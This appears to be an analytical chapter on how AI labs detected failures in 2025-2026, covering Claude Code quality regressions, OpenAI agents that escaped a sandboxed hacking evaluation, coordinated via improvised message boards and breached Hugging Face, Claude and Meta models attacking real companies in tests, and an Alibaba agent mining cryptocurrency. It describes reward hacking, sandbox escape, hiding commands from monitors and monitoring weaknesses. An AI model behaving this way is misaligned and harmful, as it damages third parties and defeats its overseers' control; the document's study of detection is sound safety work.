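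Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints, and resolved most of the problems within the next two weeks. So deciding that there was something to investigate caused at least as much of the delay as the investigation did. Afterward the company developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, and to build tools for tracing complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

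### The same complaint in 2026

Seven months later, on April 23, 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the problems to three separate changes. On March 4 the company reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, to make it faster. On March 26 it released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later step, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming.

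The company undid or fixed all three by April 20. The faults were in the product built around the model and did not affect customers who connected to the models directly, so better tests of the servers would not have caught them.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the March 26 bug partly because many employees used a version meant for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An unrelated internal experiment also interfered, and a separate change to the display hid the bug in most sessions even when engineers tried the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the April 16 instruction. Anthropic found a 3 percent drop on one test only after it ran a broader set.

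*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first responded to users by attributing the problems to deliberate changes that made the tool faster and used less of customers' allowances. This was accurate about the March 4 change, which Anthropic had announced. But like Crundwell's remark that the state was late with its payments, it was a true explanation for only part of the problem, and it may have made the rest harder to notice.

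Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can check only some of the details. In 2026, users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power at their expense. Anthropic said in both 2025 and 2026 that it never deliberately makes its models worse. Some independent evidence supports the 2026 faults. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user who analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude had shifted from studying a problem first toward editing code right away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. Her records were more useful than thousands of general complaints because they showed what had changed and when.

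Anthropic now promises that more of its employees will use the exact public version of Claude, and that it will gradually release changes that might make Claude less capable. OpenAI had taken a similar step the previous autumn after complaints about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all internal use to the same setup as its customers and changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced it. They found no single large fault, but some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users who had insisted for weeks that something was broken were partly right, although neither the team's own experience nor the product's main statistics had shown a problem.

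### What each kind of error demands of a detector

The Patriot's clock lost about three thousandths of a second an hour, and the error accumulated. Anyone who compared the system with its own state an hour earlier would have seen almost no change. A slow error shows up only against a fixed reference, such as an accurate clock or a measurement from the day the system was installed. Whoever monitors the system also needs a threshold, calculated in advance, at which the error becomes dangerous. The Israeli recorders supplied the measurement, but Huntsville never calculated the threshold. There is usually time to act on a slow error, and a scheduled restart can be enough to fix it.

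Slow errors are also easy to excuse while they are small. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After a new model came out in November 2025, use of the word rose by 175 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time. The habit grew in later models until the company traced it to a training reward meant for a "nerdy" personality setting. A few mentions of goblins do no harm, so ignoring them was reasonable, but it would have been wiser to set a limit then on how common they could become.

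Knight's error grew too fast for people to do much about it. Its unwanted positions increased by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the 33 Account's $2 million limit had been able to stop the router, it would have done so in about a second. Senior staff noticed the problem quickly by human standards, and the firm still lost $460 million. For errors this fast, the detector has to be in the path of the activity and stop it without waiting for human approval. It will sometimes stop legitimate business, so it suits activities that are safe to interrupt, such as a broker's trading, which can pause for ten minutes. The American commanders worried about their recorders because a missile battery under attack may not be able to pause.

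Claude's faults affected only some users, and an average over all users is the wrong way to detect such faults, however accurate it is. Detecting them requires comparing groups, such as one type of server with another or last week's version with this week's. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The nerdy setting produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", which makes the word nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere.

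The more groups a company compares, the more of them will look bad by chance. If it tests 100 healthy groups every day with a method that wrongly flags one in twenty, it will get about five false alarms a day. User complaints can help it tell real faults from false alarms if it can trace each complaint to the server and version involved. If a server that scores badly in the tests also served the users who complained, chance is a much less likely explanation.

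## OpenAI, May to July 2026: early signals before agents broke into Hugging Face

Unlike Anthropic's engineers, who had to search for faults they could not see, OpenAI's staff noticed AI agents breaking their limits about six weeks before the same kind of behavior led to a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until July 20.

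OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report on August 26 and summarized it the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both center on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most a model could do, OpenAI runs the test on models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Each agent is supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct connection to the internet.

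Agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store called Artifactory. Many agents shared the same login to it. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the later attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

### What staff knew before the break-in

The first message board appeared during training, in work unrelated to hacking. On May 12 an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and, separately, internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

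That team therefore knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating and that some of them could get out, the two facts that mattered most in July. OpenAI has not explained how the team interpreted this or whom it told.

The second signal came on June 27, when a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The diagnosis was quick and accurate, but the on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The responders apparently did not discover that agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

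OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. A likely one is that ExploitGym is designed to make agents attack software, so an alert that looks like an attack seems normal there. "It's the hacking test" correctly explained where the scan came from, but the agents were supposed to attack a practice target and were instead attacking OpenAI's own network. Staff at Société Générale made a similar mistake when they found the source of a discrepancy and treated the discrepancy as resolved.

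Late on July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken over the store. This time they quickly took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online early on July 6. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

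This was a competent response to a break-in at one server. But the leaders in charge of it did not know that the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Closing one hole did not stop the agents from looking for others, and if the leaders had known about the board, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would find another way out. Knight Capital's repair after its 2011 trading loss was too narrow in the same way.

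The repair also made the problem look solved. Rebuilding the store cleared the message board, and the agents' first attempts to reach the internet through the new version failed. The agents reached it at 00:06 UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but writes in the summary that they "should have". The second version is fairer. The description in the title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) fits June 27, when responders had a live case. It fits May less well, because apparently nobody had classed the team's observation as an incident. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Hopkins lists this problem among the ways warnings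 fail.

### From the restart to the alert

An agent started a new message board on July 8. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board by July 13, and that roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

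The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the platform. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. Some agents recognized that this was wrong. One reasoned that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. Nobody at OpenAI was reading the transcripts containing these objections at the time.

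OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between July 5 and July 19. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, the security tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package store. Staff again traced the activity to ExploitGym, and this time they responded by stopping the runs, starting at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services and took administrator control of a group of research computers.

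On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies were in effect reconciling independent records, which matched on the first day they compared them. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

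OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 staff found a little-used version still running.

### What the training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records from training and testing to find out where the behavior came from. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends only on the result, a model can earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

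In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the computer it was working on to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

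OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The agents in the July attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open.

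This resembles a bank that pays a trader for reported profit without asking how he made it. But a rising rate during training does not prove that the rewards caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that they may have contributed. OpenAI also says that most of the cheating was much simpler, such as finding an answer on a public website, and that developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut. A grader that penalized every unexpected method would make the models less useful.

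The test itself made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the more effort OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

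Most of these agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

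### The remedies

OpenAI already had monitors, which are AI systems that read agents' written reasoning and actions and flag suspicious ones. Before July, it used them on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. As a result, no person or AI system was reading the reasoning of the agents with the fewest safeguards.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For its newer Astra models, it also requires monitoring of all other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

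The duty to pause is the most valuable of these changes because staff would need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop one. The time limit would also have helped on July 19. Allowing half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to clear the alert would have led to a pause by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

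Under the rule, an alert should count as false only if the agents were staying within the limits of the test. The responders in June correctly established that the scan came from a hacking test, and someone under pressure could treat that as enough to clear the alert. OpenAI's planned list of behaviors that require escalation would help, since it includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, but the company was still writing it in August.

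OpenAI also promised to specify which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This addresses the decision to resume testing on July 7. But a named person could have approved that restart in good faith without knowing what colleagues had seen in May and June. Whoever holds that authority should have to ask other teams about related incidents before approving a restart.

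OpenAI is also building stricter isolation for its agents and changing its training so that models earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is developing a way to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and eventually to end runs automatically if nobody responds to an alert. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested the safeguards. Such a delay sets an AI company back, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

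### Would the new monitors have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have "paged our security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". According to its timeline, the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 UTC on July 10.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
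|---|---|---|
| Agents regain access to the internet | July 8, 00:06 | 77 |
| An agent starts the new message board | July 8, 16:01 | 61 |
| Agents break into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company | July 9, 08:30 | 44 |
| Latest time for a page that fits the claim | July 10, 04:38 | 24 |
| An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials on the board | July 10, 09:41 | 19 |
| Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | 0 |

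The monitors could have missed the first two days of activity and still met this deadline. They would also have had plenty to read, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. The claim is therefore plausible, but an alert just over a day ahead would have come about 20 hours after the agents broke into the application at Modal. To protect that customer too, the monitors would have had to react to the first internet access or to the message board.

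The evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behavior that occurred in this incident, so the same incident is not a fair test of the monitor. A better test would use misconduct the monitor's developers had never studied.

It would also count false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, according to METR, but did not publish how many harmless ones the monitor would have flagged. A monitor that flagged every agent would meet the deadline, but staff would soon learn to ignore it. METR did not check the claim, because verifying OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

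The monitors also depend on accurate and revealing transcripts. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The agents described in their reasoning how they were trying to deceive, which would have helped a monitor catch them, but the reasoning of later models may be less revealing. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning reveals about possible misbehavior.

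Even a perfect alert would have left people to decide whether to stop the agents. On June 27, the security tool worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the evaluation continued. It seems likely that better monitors would have warned OpenAI in time, but much less certain that anyone would have stopped the agents without the new duty to pause.

### The German wiki

While some agents were using OpenAI's package store as a message board, others were using DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 different names. The agents shared test answers and ways around their restrictions. About half chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

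The site's moderator noticed the posts on June 2 (Business Today, 2026), 25 days before OpenAI's network alert. By mid-June there were thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, and the agents created backup pages to survive the cleanup. The moderator was the first person outside OpenAI to see the problem, but anyone running a small website would probably take such posts for spam, so there was little reason to think an AI company needed to hear about them.

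*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters story by Seetharaman and Satter, made the episode public on September 4. Independent researchers had found the messages in late August while searching the internet for traces of AI agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept the episode quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine this wider pattern of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers.

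OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison called this denial specific and quite narrow. It covers the lawyers but not the other colleagues Reuters's sources mentioned, and it does not explain why OpenAI kept the episode quiet.

Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki, and that OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had applied any pressure. The Reuters story of September 4 makes a somewhat different accusation, of secrecy and resistance to a wider investigation. The evidence that OpenAI stayed silent is good, since it confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. The evidence of pressure on staff is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources and, in its strongest form, on a secondhand description of what they said.

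OpenAI defended leaving the wiki out of its report on the Hugging Face attack by saying the two were unrelated. That is partly reasonable, but the report also called the attack an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". If Reuters's sources are right, some officials already knew that a second large group of agents had built a message board elsewhere. The researchers who found the wiki think those agents were answering research questions and had permission only to read the web. If so, it is harder to blame the behavior on hacking tests, although the damage on the wiki was far less serious than in the attack.

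On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had found agents' messages on websites besides the wiki. One researcher counted 18 sites and another group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten. OpenAI replied that a broader review had so far found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face break-in in severity or scale. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

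### How independent was the outside review?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior but set the scope of the review. The review covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. It excluded the message board in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and remedies. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

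Critics thought this was far too little. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash with the wreckage destroyed and only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

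METR's own disclosures partly support Krueger's point. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

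Wildeford's comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the researchers had much of the evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and twice invited them back after they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. But this was far too much material for three people, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

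The resulting account details what the agents did but includes almost nothing on what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI is still the main source on its own decisions, and no outsider has published answers to the questions left open by the events of May 26 and June 27, such as whom the first team told and why the on-call staff let the evaluation run. The inquiries into Barings also had gaps, but they at least examined the managers.

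### Regulators and courts since September

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI released it with six reports of such behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues internally, which could have helped the team that saw the message board in May.

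The next day, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI had mentioned some of this activity in its August report and said it had no evidence linking the activity to the July attack. Even so, it was another sign that agents would use other people's credentials against Hugging Face.

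Members of Congress were dissatisfied with OpenAI's answers. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complains that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as open as dozens of members had asked in August. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing continued after staff had detected the behavior. His criticism is fair for June 27, when responders knew about the message board and let the agents continue, but less fair to the leaders who restarted the tests on July 7, who had made repairs and did not know about the board. At the end of September, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

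The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

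In November the State of California also sued. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has tested this allegation. If it is right, the signals OpenAI described in August were only a small part of what its staff could have seen. Repeated loss of control in testing might also help explain the decision on June 27, as another case of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

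The European Union has moved more slowly but has stronger powers. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki. In October its AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose agents had attacked three other organizations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office made the demand after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

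By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

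## Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, 2025 to 2026: agent activity found late or by someone else

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that, starting in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests of hacking skill. The transcripts had recorded the break-ins, but nobody had read them closely enough to notice.

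### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Each run was a single attempt by an agent at a test task. On the first day, Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

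All six took place in test environments built by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks before release. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open.

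| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and took credentials and data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and used credentials stolen from a security company that installed it | Considered the possibility, decided it was in a simulation and continued |
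| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security system had removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The removal protected other users, but no one at Anthropic learned from it that the company's model had published the package.

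Anthropic needed about a day to find attacks that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Almost all of the delay came before it decided to look, which it did only because of another company's bad news.

### A connection nobody tested

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it before the review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Neither company says exactly who assumed what. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

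Irregular argues that the attacks were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

Arithmetic supports part of this defense. Suppose a reviewer had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random and understood every one perfectly. The chance of finding at least one of the six bad runs would have been

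1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. But only the attacks were rare. The open connection was part of the setup, so it was presumably there in every run of the affected tests. Anyone who had tried to load a public website from one of those machines would have discovered it before the first run.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". According to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut off all internet access until it has a new way to contain the models.

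Giving the fictional company a real company's name was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that its invented names do not belong to anyone, but it missed this one. It blames human oversight, says the real domain was not widely known, and notes that people constantly register new domains. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that these are three different causes. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last one.

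### The incident the first search missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit that had examined OpenAI's agents, Anthropic found some that its July search had missed, from models with internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic had therefore missed the earliest attack for at least six months.

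The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Someone found the missing item while assembling records for a different purpose, as happened with Dixon's hidden bank account.

In its September account, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other work. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

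### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests rather than in Claude's inclinations. It had some good reasons for this view: Claude's task was to attack computers, the instructions said everything was simulated, and nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it identified the target as real.

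By September Anthropic had changed its mind about Claude's part in the incidents. It now found two kinds of misalignment. Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, which Anthropic called biased reasoning, and had kept pursuing its task when this could cause harm, which Anthropic called recklessness. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

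Anthropic got some of the new evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. When it changed the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in its original run, but when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time.

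Anthropic also found an earlier decision that may have contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practiced on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped these exercises because staff doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks it was a mistake to drop the exercises.

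Choosing the second version was understandable at the time, since a small change in a noisy test is weak evidence. But employees noticed the better usability every day, while the possible harm showed up only as a slightly worse score. Someone should have run a larger test before dismissing the worse score.

The September account explains more convincingly why Claude attacked real systems, but the July account explains more about why Anthropic did not know. Even a model with worse intentions would have had difficulty attacking anyone from a properly closed environment, and the open connection would have gone undetected if the model had behaved well. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

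All of this information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how serious the incidents look, although its second account is less flattering than its first. Its agreement with METR provides for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets eight weeks, which may be extended, along with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and permission to hear confidential information from employees. These terms are considerably broader than those of the OpenAI review, which excluded most of what the staff knew and did.

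### Meta hears from its contractor

Irregular was also testing models for Anthropic's competitors. On August 5, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during an evaluation. The Information had reported the case earlier that day, identifying the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and adding that it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said the model was supposed to attack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name.

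Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI also acknowledged that, separately from the Hugging Face break-in, one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular test.

Meta learned of its case "when Irregular notified us," a spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Uh-Oh. Which Company's AI Model Is Reportedly a Hacker Now, Too?*, promising a full retrospective once the company had the facts. Meta did not tell Gizmodo when the notice arrived. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one of its customers, so Meta probably heard in the following nine days. If so, the discovery traces back through Irregular's review and Anthropic's review to OpenAI's disclosure to Hugging Face.

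Meta therefore relied on Irregular, the company that had made the mistake, to find and report it. Irregular did report it, but apparently only after another customer had discovered it. Irregular declined to say whether the mistake had affected any clients besides the three that had come forward, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

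Its mid-August postmortem did not give a total either. Irregular wrote that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replied in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because each victim needs to find out what a model took or changed, whatever the cause. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had an incident of its own while testing Mythos 5, had just released a more useful report, which gave the names of the models, the number of incidents and the times at which staff detected them.

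The security expert Katie Moussouris says in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" such behavior and by the lack of real-time monitoring. The dates support her in Anthropic's case, but Meta's delay cannot be measured without the date of the attack. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raises similar doubts about how well the company detects anomalies and asks how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. A contractor can bring expertise and an outside view, but Meta still needed its own way of finding out what its model was doing.

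### Mining at Alibaba

At Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the first signal came from a firewall. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a joint team there, mainly describes how the team built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. Its safety section describes an episode during training, when the model was practicing tasks by running code on Alibaba's servers.

Early one morning the firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers. Some of the traffic appeared to be probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do many calculations to earn digital money. The team treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident and suspected either a badly configured firewall or an intruder.

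This was a sensible first guess, because intruders often use stolen computing power for mining and the team had not instructed the agent to do anything of the kind. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs recorded the agent starting the actions that caused it.

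The team concluded that the agent had diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another episode, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone control the server remotely. Neither action was necessary for its tasks. The team later gathered logs from the whole dataset, classified the unsafe behavior they contained and created new training examples in which an agent acts safely.

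The firewall and the training logs were independent records of the same activity, so comparing them was a form of reconciliation. Either was easy to misread alone, because the firewall alerts showed suspicious traffic without its cause, and the training logs contained the cause among many other commands. The team found the cause by matching the times in the two records, which required no new monitoring equipment.

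Computing power was another possible signal. Mining uses processors that the company pays for, much as Leeson's losses used cash that London had to send. Comparing the computing power each job used with what it should have needed might have revealed the diversion. The team does not say how much mining took place, so it is unclear whether the difference was large enough to notice.

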